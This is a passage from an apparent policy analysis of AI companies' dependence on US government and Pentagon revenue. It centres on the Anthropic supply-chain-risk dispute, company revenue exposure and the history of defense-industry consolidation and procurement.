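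Michael argued that the law and Pentagon policy already covered Anthropic's concerns. He offered to acknowledge the surveillance laws and the department's autonomous weapons policies in writing, and invited the company to join the military's AI ethics board. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the military was also developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. Anthropic said the proposed wording would let the military disregard its safeguards at will.

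The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but may not become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". Thayer thought the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war.

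On this view, the government is setting rules for its own use of a product. Anthropic could keep its usage policy for everyone else, campaign for AI regulation and choose its other customers. A common clause on military use would meet one test of a state-directed system, since the companies would work under the same terms, but it would not mean that the government was directing what they built or withheld beyond its own purchases.

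The view also addresses part of the fear that AI companies' leaders could use their systems to seize power. An executive who can shut off a military system during a war has power that no voter gave them. Someone can distrust the current administration and still want these decisions made by officials, who answer to Congress and the courts.

The integration side's best reply is that a buyer who dislikes a product can stop buying it, and the designation went further than that. In his first announcement, which was broader than the later formal finding, Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, according to the trade groups' brief. Before the designation, Tech Policy Press had published an argument that the government's security powers were not meant to make a company accept terms it had rejected. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, had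 also told DefenseScoop that she saw a struggle over control and power, with no real security concern behind it.

AFPI answers part of this by arguing that even a well-meaning vendor creates an operational risk if it can withhold or alter technology that the military relies on. That is a good reason to remove the vendor's models from military systems, but it does not explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

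A company may also be less free to decline government business once it has taken some on. AFPI argued that the government may treat a company's conditions on use as a supply-chain concern once its technology is "materially intertwined" with national security operations (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). AFPI's position, combined with Thayer's statement, leaves a company free to refuse before it signs its first contract but much less free afterward, which is close to the lock-in the integration argument predicts.

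The appeal to democracy also leaves open who should write the rules. Tillipman points out that contracts lack the public deliberation behind a statute and bind only the parties that sign them. The government can act on its own decision about what is lawful, while a company may wait months or years for a remedy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with some of AI's risks, such as that it could combine scattered and individually harmless data into a full picture of a person's life.

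An article in Lawfare concluded that Congress should set the limits, because only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president. This is consistent with Michael's point that a company should not have the last word on military policy, but it does not leave the decision to the Pentagon.

### Where the three views conflict

The sharpest disagreement is over vendors' usage policies. Tillipman treats them as ordinary contract terms, Wei and Shu see them as a threat to the state's authority, and Michael objects to private companies making public policy. If Michael is right, the government should override some of the commercial freedom that the market view relies on.

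Views on competition also conflict. According to the market view, competition will protect the companies, while Michael wants several suppliers so that the military can do without any one of them. Toh and Mullins doubt that competition will end the military's dependence on private industry, given what happened after the Cold War. Wei and Shu's solution would leave an individual company with little power to insist on its terms, because officials could easily swap one model for another.

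The same evidence can therefore support one view and weaken another. If the Pentagon replaced Claude easily, the state was less dependent than Toh and Mullins suggest, and the next company to refuse would have less leverage. The accountability view is harder to test because it is mainly about who ought to decide. It could be right even if the companies became part of a state-directed system.

### The five disputed questions

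The two sides differ on five questions of fact.

1. Revenue: How much do AI companies earn from the government, and could they replace the money? The market view needs them to be able to give it up. The integration argument can survive a low figure if refusing the government also costs a company civilian sales.

2. The record of earlier suppliers: Did companies that sold to the military for decades come under its direction, as Melman argued? Toh and Mullins' history suggests that they became powerful enough for the government to depend on them.

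3. Accreditation: Do security approvals make it costly for companies to leave government work, or do they mainly leave the government with too few approved companies to choose from?

4. Common terms: Do "any lawful use" clauses remove the differences between suppliers? Companies might keep real differences through negotiated limits or through technical controls over their models.

5. Refusal: Can a company reject the government's terms and keep its cloud hosts, most of its civilian customers and a fair chance at later government contracts?

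## How much AI firms depend on government revenue

A company can usually refuse the demands of a customer that provides a fraction of a percent of its income, but it has to take them seriously if that customer provides a fifth. According to published figures, most frontier AI companies are much closer to the first case. But losing the government's approval can also drive away other customers. In its court filings, Anthropic expected to lose far more from customers who feared the government's disapproval than from the Pentagon's contracts.

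### The monopsony formula

Economists measure a dominant buyer's power by how far it can push the price per unit, P, below V, the value it places on the last unit it buys. If sellers supply more only at a higher price, buying one more unit also raises the price of all the others. The extra unit then costs the buyer P × (1 + 1/ε), where ε is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers increase their supply when the price rises by 1 percent.

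The buyer keeps buying until this cost equals V. Rearranging gives the standard formula:

(V − P) / P = 1 / ε

With a supply elasticity of 2, a buyer that values a service at $90 pays two-thirds of that, or $60, and the $30 gap is half the price. With an elasticity of 20, the same buyer pays about $86, because sellers would cut their supply sharply if it offered much less.

The formula assumes sellers have only one customer. If the government offers an AI company much less than its other customers do, the company can use its computing capacity to serve them instead. This makes supply to the government very elastic, so the government pays close to the market price.

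The formula fits classified work better, because the government is the only buyer. Once a company has paid to build a version for Secret networks, it may accept a low price rather than earn nothing. Before building it, though, the company can ask for a price that covers the cost, or decline the work.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Both companies had other customers, so these offers look more like introductory discounts, meant to win users who would pay more later, than proof that the government was a dominant buyer.

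The formula also covers only prices, while the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about permitted uses. A company deciding whether to accept a contract term has to compare what it would lose by accepting with what it would lose by refusing.

### Revenue by company

Anthropic's revenue has grown so quickly that any calculation of the government's share of it soon goes out of date. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). It took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Bloomberg, cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

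SpaceX is the only frontier AI developer in this group that publishes the US government's share of its revenue. That share was 20.9 percent in 2025, down from 24.2 percent in 2024 and 25.2 percent in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). The table compares these figures with rounded totals from the other public companies' annual reports and, for OpenAI, from press reports.

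| Company | Total revenue | Known US government revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $13 billion (2025) | no total published |
| Anthropic | $33.1 billion (January to September 2026) | over $150 million a year expected from the Defense Department before the designation |
| Alphabet (Google) | about $403 billion (2025) | no total published |
| Microsoft | about $282 billion (year to June 2025) | no total published |
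| Amazon | about $717 billion (2025) | no total published |
| SpaceX, including xAI | $18.7 billion (2025) | $3.9 billion, or 21 percent |
| Palantir | about $4.5 billion (2025) | about $1.9 billion, or 41 percent |

Accounting rules put an upper limit on some of the missing figures. A public company in the United States has to disclose any customer that provides at least 10 percent of its revenue, and the whole federal government counts as one customer. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon report no such customer, so each earns less than 10 percent of its revenue from federal agencies. Federal sales could still be large, since 10 percent of Amazon's revenue is about $72 billion.

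Palantir depends on the federal government for about two-fifths of its revenue. The large technology companies all get a much smaller share of their revenue from federal business.

Most of SpaceX's government revenue probably has nothing to do with AI, because the company also launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) notes that the $18.7 billion total includes past results from xAI and the social network X, which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026.

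The investor Tomasz Tunguz broke the total down into $11.4 billion from Starlink, $4.1 billion from space and $3.2 billion from AI. The AI figure includes X's advertising and subscriptions. If xAI's Pentagon award ran for two years and paid out in full, it would bring in $100 million a year, about 3 percent of the AI unit's 2025 revenue.

But the AI unit relies on the rest of SpaceX for money. Its operating loss in 2025 was about twice its revenue, and Starlink was the company's only profitable business, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). SpaceX's $3.9 billion in government sales also exceeded the AI unit's revenue. In its public filing, the company warned that the government could "declare us ineligible to receive new contracts". If a dispute over xAI's Grok model put launch or satellite contracts at risk, SpaceX would have a strong reason to give way,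 even if the Pentagon paid little for Grok itself.

### Contract ceilings and actual spending

Estimates of a company's dependence on the Pentagon differ widely depending on whether they use contract ceilings or actual commitments. The $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's award would equal about 1.5 percent of its 2025 revenue if the Pentagon paid it all in one year, but the Pentagon committed only about 0.015 percent of that revenue at signing. OpenAI has since taken on more military work, so the military share of its revenue may now be higher, but the ceiling is little help in estimating it.

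The money committed under JWCC, the shared cloud contract, is also small for the companies that receive it. Amazon has the largest share, roughly $550 million over more than three years, which is less than 0.1 percent of its revenue in 2025 alone. These companies have other federal contracts, including with the intelligence agencies, but JWCC by itself gives the Pentagon very little financial power over them.

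The government can also cancel an agreement before its spending reaches the ceiling. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its appeal, states that the Defense Department cancelled the company's two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, after designating the company a supply-chain risk. The agreement was still in its first year.

### Direct and indirect exposure

A company's direct exposure is the money it would lose if the government stopped buying from it. Its indirect exposure, which can matter more, is the money it would lose from everyone else as a result.

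Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue has a Pentagon contract with a $200 million ceiling over two years. The contract pays at most $100 million a year on average, or 1 percent of revenue. Now suppose that another 10 percent comes from defense contractors, and the government makes them stop using the company's products altogether. The share of revenue at risk rises to 11 percent, only one-eleventh of which comes directly from the government.

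In March 2026, Anthropic executives gave the court estimates of how much revenue the company could lose. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the company's public-sector business, expected to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Defense Department contracts. That is more than the cancelled agreement could have paid per year on average, so it must include other work. The company had expected annual public-sector sales of more than $500 million in 2026, which could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defense contractors cut ties.

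Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, based the larger estimates on how customers might interpret the government's actions. His declaration, excerpted in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, describes a narrow and a broad interpretation. The narrow one, that contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, put hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue at risk. Under the broad one, customers would fear losing their federal contracts if they did any business with Anthropic.

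Rao thought defense contractors were the most likely to take the broad reading. He estimated that revenue from them and from other customers dependent on the department could fall by 50 to 100 percent. The loss across the whole company, adjusted for how likely each customer was to react this way, could reach "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

The share of revenue this represents depends on the date. Mowshowitz put third-quarter growth at 45 percent, which implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic made its estimates in the first quarter, when revenue was running at about $19 billion a year. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be about $50 billion.

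| Possible annual loss | Amount | Share at the first-quarter pace | Share of likely 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contracts | over $150 million | 0.8 percent | 0.3 percent |
| All expected public-sector sales | over $500 million | 2.6 percent | 1 percent |
| All customers, including those who leave out of fear | at least $2 billion | at least 10 percent | at least 4 percent |

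In the last row, "multiple billions" is taken to mean at least two billion. At the first-quarter pace, the total is close to the 11 percent in the invented example, and most of it again comes from other customers. The Pentagon's own contracts were a small part of Anthropic's business even though, according to Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), Claude was the only frontier model on the department's classified systems at the time.

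Some customers had already reacted. According to The Standard, a partner switched to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, ending more than $100 million in expected sales. Talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions stalled. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, citing the situation with the Pentagon. These examples are good evidence that the dispute reached civilian customers, but the named amounts total hundreds of millions of dollars, well short of the billions in Rao's forecast.

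PitchBook (2026) estimated that businesses provided 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year. A dispute between Anthropic and the government might worry these customers, since those with federal contracts have more to lose from it than individual subscribers do. But Anthropic has so many large customers that losing any one of them would not do much damage.

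### A contained risk or a crippling one

In April 2026, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It saw less financial risk than Anthropic did, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military decisions during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* reproduces the order.

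The judges doubted the size of the loss partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly told customers that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected, since the designation covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The judges also cited evidence that the refusal had helped the company, including a rise in app downloads and an article that called the lost $200 million a good marketing investment. But they accepted that Anthropic had documented potentially significant losses, especially if other agencies followed the Pentagon, and that it might never recover the money.

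A federal trial court was more pessimistic about the harm to Anthropic. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government's actions threatened to cripple the company. But the two courts were considering different measures. The appeals court was reviewing a designation that left contractors free to use Claude in other work. The trial court was also considering President Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

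Anthropic had reasons to describe the risk differently to customers, whom it wanted to reassure, and to judges, whom it wanted to convince that it needed urgent help. The two accounts are still compatible, because customers whom the designation does not legally cover may leave anyway. Rao's estimate depended on that possibility.

Anthropic's later results suggest that it avoided the worst outcome Rao had warned of, in which frightened investors would leave it unable to train its next models. By March, the company had raised more than $60 billion from investors since its founding. By October, according to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz blamed less popular models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

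This record is only a partial test of the government's power, because the trial court blocked the broader measures on March 26, about a month after they began. Anthropic's sales rose, but they might have risen faster without the dispute. The increase does show that a fast-growing AI company can survive exclusion from Pentagon work while its other customers remain legally free to stay.

### Exposure through investors and suppliers

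A government can frighten away a frontier AI company's investors and business partners as well as its customers. These companies need investment and enormous amounts of computing power, and some of their most important partners sell to the Pentagon.

Anthropic disclosed in its brief that Amazon and Google each own at least 10 percent of the company. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. Amazon and Google also supply cloud services to the military. Hegseth's first announcement, read literally, would have made them choose between Anthropic and their Pentagon contracts.

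Amazon would not necessarily have chosen the Pentagon over Anthropic. Its investment in Anthropic was more than ten times what the Pentagon had committed to Amazon under JWCC. But comparing only these two sums would understate the pressure on Amazon, which also had to consider its intelligence contracts and its relations with the rest of the government.

SpaceX would have faced a similar choice. Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios. That is $15 billion a year, nearly four times what the US government paid SpaceX in 2025. The government's share of SpaceX's revenue is therefore likely to fall. One of the Pentagon's main contractors also now has a large financial interest in a company the Pentagon has excluded.

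These links both extend and limit the government's power. An order that cut Anthropic off from all military contractors would have hurt some of the companies the Pentagon most wants to keep. A start-up without such valuable partners would have less protection against such an order.

### What the government offers besides money

AI companies also want things from the government that do not appear in their sales figures, such as help protecting their models from foreign spies. The National Security Agency opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to share information about threats with companies, and no private security firm has the same access to foreign intelligence. This help could matter more to a frontier developer than a small contract, because anyone who stole its models would get the product of billions of dollars of training.

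Government help with energy and land is worth even more. AI companies need large data centers, which need power lines, permits and sites. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to make federal land available for them. The Energy Department selected four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, or 4,000 times the ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. A permit that brought a data center into service a few months earlier could easily be worth more to the company than the whole agreement.

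Export controls give the government power over sales to private customers too. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company turned them off for all customers to make sure it complied. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the department later lifted the restrictions. Linthicum, a commentator quoted in Fortune (2026), thought OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue.

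A government contract can also improve a company's reputation. A bank may trust a model more if the military has approved it for sensitive work, and may worry if the military calls the same model a danger. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government's actions could lead to "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) points out that such warnings are common in prospectuses, particularly those of government contractors. The halved contract is better evidence of this harm because a customer acted on the concern. But Anthropic gained admirers by refusing, so losing the government's approval does not damage every company's reputation in the same way.

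These benefits give the Pentagon more bargaining power only if officials make them depend on military contracts. A company can apply for a data center permit without selling anything to the Defense Department. Another department issued the export order against Anthropic under separate powers, and lifted it while the dispute over military use continued. The order is strong evidence that the government can interrupt an AI company's sales, but it gives little reason to think the Pentagon can use that threat to win a contract dispute. Executives may still fear that a contract dispute could affect other government decisions about their company, especially after the president ordered every agency to stop using one company's products.

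### What public figures cannot show

The biggest gap in the public record is classified spending. The government publishes the total budgets for its intelligence programs, about $106 billion in fiscal year 2024, but not how much of that went to AI companies. If 1 percent did, a share chosen only for illustration, the companies would have received about $1 billion, more than the combined $800 million ceiling on the Pentagon's four awards of summer 2025.

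Secret sales count toward a company's total revenue and are subject to the 10 percent disclosure rule, so Google, Microsoft and Amazon are unlikely to depend on large hidden government payments. This offers less assurance about a young company that does not yet publish audited accounts.

Sales through other companies are also hard to trace. When an agency uses Claude through Palantir or Amazon's cloud, federal spending records may list only Palantir or Amazon. That company pays the AI company, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the payment began as government money. Adding up only the contracts in the AI company's own name would miss these sales, while counting the full Palantir or Amazon contract would include software, staff and computing that the AI company never supplied.

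Published revenue figures cover past sales, but executives also consider future ones. Anthropic told the court that annualized revenue from its public-sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. It expected that business to reach multiple billions of dollars within five years. A company may therefore put up with demands from a customer that pays it little today if it expects that customer to become one of its largest.

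## What long dependence on military buyers did to earlier suppliers

The United States has kept a large private arms industry in peacetime only since the early Cold War. Its companies provide the longest record of what happens to firms that sell to one dominant government buyer for decades. Many of them came to depend on the Pentagon, but often because their civilian markets had shrunk, so they are an uncertain guide to AI companies, whose civilian sales are growing quickly.

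According to CSBA (2011), a defense think tank, government arsenals made almost all of the Army's ordnance from 1812 until the Second World War, when they could not meet demand and production shifted to private companies. The Korean War and the Cold War then made the private arms industry permanent.

Several earlier suppliers had large civilian businesses. Ford founded Ford Aerospace in 1956, and General Motors set up a defense division in 1959 (Mullins 2025, *The Myths of the Last Supper*). At that stage, these companies looked more like today's Google or Microsoft than a modern weapons maker.

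### From 51 contractors to five

The number of large aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to five during the 1990s, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The five were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. All are prime contractors, which hold the main contract for a weapon and hire other companies to make parts of it. The same report counts the American contractors left for each type of weapon:

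| Weapon type | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 defense industry leaders to a dinner that one guest later named the Last Supper. Perry showed them a graph of how many more companies there were than the shrinking budget could support. He urged them to merge and said the Defense Department would repay some of their restructuring costs.

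Brookings' *Merger Mania* reports that the chief executives of Martin Marietta, Lockheed, Loral and Hughes pressed Perry to have the Pentagon repay merger costs. In July 1993 John Deutch, the undersecretary for acquisition, decided that contractors could bill the department for those costs. It had received 30 requests by the time Brookings wrote, and Lockheed Martin alone expected at least $1 billion.

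Mullins, a former adviser to the deputy secretary of defense, doubts that the dinner caused the mergers. The industry had begun to shrink much earlier. One study she cites found that the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, although military spending grew sharply in the first half of the decade. In 1992, a Pentagon official in the previous administration had already told executives that mergers were inevitable.

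In *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s*, Brady and Greenfield (2010) compared defense mergers with those in other industries. The structural breaks in the defense data, or dates when the pattern changed, roughly matched changes in the wider economy, including its merger waves. Brady and Greenfield concluded that the industry would probably have consolidated without the Pentagon's explicit approval.

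The timing is still consistent with some government influence. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) found that the five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract money stayed roughly flat for nine years, then began to rise quickly in 1994, the year after the dinner. The share rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000. But budgets were falling and companies in other industries were merging at the same time, so the dates alone cannot show how much the Pentagon's encouragement mattered.

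Even after the fall from 51 contractors to five, more than two-thirds of the contract money in 2000 still went to companies outside the top five. The Pentagon lost most of its choice in particular markets, such as missiles, 90 percent of which it now buys from three sources.

The government could stop a merger as well as encourage one. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman announced a deal in 1997 and abandoned it the next year, after the Justice Department challenged it with the Pentagon's support. An ordinary customer has less influence over who owns its suppliers. But the Pentagon did not choose the merger partners or run the merged companies, so the episode does not fully match Melman's picture of a head office managing its divisions. The executives' success in winning the repayments fits Galbraith better, since he thought the government and its suppliers influenced each other.

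The Pentagon is trying to add AI suppliers. Its 2022 report recommended other transaction agreements to attract new companies, and the department used them for its four frontier AI awards in 2025.

### What the mergers did to contracts

Carril and Duggan mainly asked whether the mergers changed how the Pentagon bought things. They used records of 4.3 million contract actions (new awards and changes to existing ones) from 1985 to 2001, which they sorted into 97 categories of goods and services. They then studied four large mergers, including Lockheed's with Martin Marietta and Boeing's with McDonnell Douglas.

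Their method relies on the fact that the same merger affects some markets much more than others. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of every company's squared market share. It is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many small sellers. If two companies with shares a and b merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

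A merger between two companies with 10 percent of the market each would raise the index by 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02. Lockheed had 21.6 percent of the market for guided missiles and Martin Marietta had 4.9 percent, so their merger should also have raised the index there by about 0.02. In guns and similar weapons, Martin Marietta had 20.7 percent but Lockheed had almost nothing, so the merger should have barely changed the index. If mergers changed the Pentagon's contracts, the change should be larger for missiles than for guns.

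The results fit that prediction. A merger of two companies, each with 10 percent of the market, raised the share of money that the Pentagon awarded without competition, or after receiving only one bid, by about 7 percentage points. That share averaged 42 percent. The same merger moved about 5 percent of the money from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, under which the government repays a contractor's costs and adds a fee. The shift to cost-plus contracts is somewhat less certain, because the result weakened when the researchers allowed for different trends in goods, services and research.

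Carril and Duggan also ran their test on the merger that the government blocked. Markets where it would have raised concentration did not become less competitive, which makes it less likely that companies merged because they already expected easier contracts. Across the Pentagon, the share of all contract actions awarded competitively rose from 70.5 percent in 1990 to 77.4 percent in 2000, so the mergers reduced competition only compared with what it would otherwise have been.

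The researchers found no sign that the merged companies charged more, despite having fewer rivals. Total spending did not rise in the markets that became more concentrated, and may have fallen. In a separate comparison of 194 major weapons programs, costs were between 1 and 2 percent higher after a contractor merged, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Carril and Duggan think the government's power as a buyer held prices down, because a contractor that overcharged on one program would face the same customer on the next. This is an inference, since their data did not include item prices and they did not measure buyer power directly. Mergers may also have saved money by letting companies share factories and staff.

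If the study's findings are right, a seller with few competitors can still be weak when it has only one important customer. This supports the first step of the integration argument for weapons makers. It also counts against expecting a small group of AI companies to gain more bargaining power than the Pentagon simply because they have few rivals. But the study measured prices and contract types, so it cannot show whether contractors followed the government's wishes in the rest of their business, and most of them had little other business.

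The move to cost-plus contracts also affected suppliers' independence. When the government repays a company's costs, it has to check them, so its auditors see far more of how the company works. Frontier AI companies mostly sell on commercial terms, which do not give officials that access.

### Keeping the production line open

The political scientist James Kurth argued that the Pentagon comes to feel responsible for its suppliers' survival. His 1972 article *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* described a "follow-on imperative". When a contractor is about to finish a large order, the government gives it a new one, often for a similar weapon, to keep the production line open and its skilled workers employed there. It also described a "bail-out imperative" to help contractors in financial trouble.

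The government has a good reason to behave this way. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* points out that the Pentagon is the only customer in this market and must ensure that supplies never stop. A shipyard able to build submarines costs billions of dollars, so a new company cannot easily replace one that closes.

Lockheed's factory in Marietta, Georgia, fits the pattern. Lockheed won the contract for the giant C-5 transport plane in 1965, while the factory was still building the smaller C-141, and the first C-5 flew the year C-141 production ended.

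In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (1984), Kurth tested his theory and several rival theories on the main weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. The two imperatives helped explain many of these decisions, but they did not easily explain the one to build missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Military strategy and the interests of government offices seemed to matter more in that case. Kurth concluded that no single theory could explain everything the Pentagon bought.

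Even a case that fits may have another explanation, because the company that built the last transport plane often knows the most about building the next one and might win on merit. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know how often a contractor finished an order and did not get another.

The contractor Fairchild built the C-82 and C-119, which were a breakthrough in military transport design. *The Jetmakers*, a history of the aircraft industry, reports that the company repeatedly tried and failed to sell the Air Force a successor of its own design. Fairchild did get some production work, so the government arguably kept the factory open while rejecting the company's designs.

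The 1990s are a bigger problem for the theory. Five of the eight companies making fixed-wing aircraft disappeared as separate contractors. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report, losing bidders leave the market when they cannot afford to keep their engineers until the next program. Mullins writes that the Clinton administration initially stretched out production schedules instead of canceling programs, and revived some that its predecessor had tried to end. Officials seem to have strongly preferred to keep production lines open, but they abandoned that preference when there was not enough money.

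In this theory, the dependence is also mutual, because a contractor needs the Pentagon's next order and the Pentagon needs the contractor to still be in business when it places one. This gives a weapons maker some security even if it displeases officials.

An AI company has less of this protection and needs it less. When a military order ends, the company can use its engineers and computers to serve civilian customers, so the Pentagon has little reason to invent work for it. The Pentagon can also replace one company's model with another's much faster than it can open a new shipyard.

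### Open competitions and repeat awards

The evidence on big contractors comes from a small number of companies and a few unusual decades. The Air Force's awards under the federal Small Business Innovation Research program, which pays small companies to develop new technology, allow a much cleaner comparison. In 2018, the Air Force began running two kinds of competition side by side. Conventional competitions asked for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, while open ones let companies propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

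Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) studied 2,283 companies in *Opening up Military Innovation*. The companies had applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many could win. Companies just above the cutoff should therefore have been much like those just below it, so if the two groups later did very differently, the award was probably the reason.

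Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital by about 12 percentage points and its chance of getting a military contract outside the program by about 11 points. It also made the company more likely to obtain a patent. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although they were worth about $150,000 each, three times as much as open awards.

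Winning a conventional award did make a company more likely to win several more from the same program. The researchers see this as a sign of lock-in, because the company keeps getting research money without selling a finished product to the military or anyone else. Officials call such companies "SBIR mills", after the program's initials. The effect was only weakly significant, so this result is less certain than the findings on open awards.

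Repeat winners also appear to be common at the Pentagon. In 2019, only about a quarter of the Defense Department's winners had not won an award from the program in the previous three years, compared with about half at the Energy Department.

Applicants to open competitions were also more likely to be in places such as Silicon Valley and to have raised venture capital before. To check whether these differences explained the results, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. An open award still raised their chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for company age, size and technology. The benefit to private investment may therefore depend partly on which companies apply.

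This is some of the best evidence that military money does not always make a company dependent. The design of the award mattered more than whether the Air Force was paying. The Pentagon's purchases of frontier AI resemble the open competitions in one important way, since the companies bring technology they already develop for other customers. If officials began asking for tightly specified models that nobody else wanted, the conventional awards would be the closer comparison.

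But a company with private investment can still depend on the military. The researchers think open awards attract venture capital partly because they show investors that a large defense customer is interested. Their main success story is Anduril, a military technology company whose private investors were betting on the Pentagon as a customer. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and by 2023 it had obtained at least $756 million in military contracts.

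Government research funding could displace research that companies would have paid for themselves, or it could lead them to spend more. The economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied industries across many rich countries, along with individual French companies. To separate cause from effect, they used changes in defense research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. When government research funding rose by 10 percent, private research spending rose by roughly 5 percent.

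Military money therefore added to private research on average. However, Belenzon and Cioaca, cited by Howell and colleagues, found that companies invest more after winning a research contract because they hope for later orders awarded without competition. A company can end up spending more of its own money on what the military may want to buy.

For the largest AI companies, either effect is probably small. The maximum value of Anthropic's cancelled Pentagon agreement was tiny compared with what the company has raised from investors. An award of that size is unlikely to determine what Anthropic researches, though it could matter a great deal to a small start-up.

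### A comparison with China

China openly pursues "military-civil fusion", a policy that aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry so that the armed forces can use civilian technology. According to the integration argument, the same thing will happen in the United States without a plan.

In 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an analysis of almost 2,900 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military, covering 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense groups and research institutes were among the biggest winners. But most organizations that won more than one contract were companies that reported no state ownership, and civilian universities won contracts too.

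The analysis covered only contracts that the military made public, and a count of contracts does not show who received the most money. The analysis is also weak evidence of whether a Chinese company could turn the military down. China's national intelligence law requires organizations to assist state intelligence work, so companies may face pressure that does not appear in any contract.

The comparison is still useful for judging the American case because it shows that a government can buy from many separately owned companies and have great power over all of them. The fact that the Pentagon has eight suppliers for classified networks is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that they are independent.

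### The customers that weapons makers lost

Many American suppliers became dependent on the military when their other customers left. Mullins traces this to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when foreign competition and a recession hurt American manufacturers just as the Reagan administration was increasing military spending. A government study of 537 industries found that the number selling at least a tenth of their output to the military, directly or indirectly, rose from 21 in 1977 to 45 by 1985.

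Shipbuilding changed the most. Since the 1930s, the government had covered half the difference in cost between American and foreign shipyards. It ended this subsidy in 1981, while planning a much larger Navy. Commercial orders collapsed, and by 1985 the military accounted for 93 percent of the work on new ships, repairs and renovation. In the aircraft industry, the military's share of output rose from 43 percent in 1977 to 66 percent in 1985 as struggling airlines ordered fewer planes.

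Companies with other businesses could leave defense contracting. General Electric was the Pentagon's third-largest contractor in 1990, and IBM, Westinghouse and Unisys were all in the top 20. By 2000, according to Carril and Duggan's lists, General Electric had fallen to ninth and the other three had dropped out of the top 20. General Electric agreed to sell its aerospace division to Martin Marietta in 1992, and IBM sold its military systems business to Loral in 1994. Most of the companies that stayed mainly made weapons.

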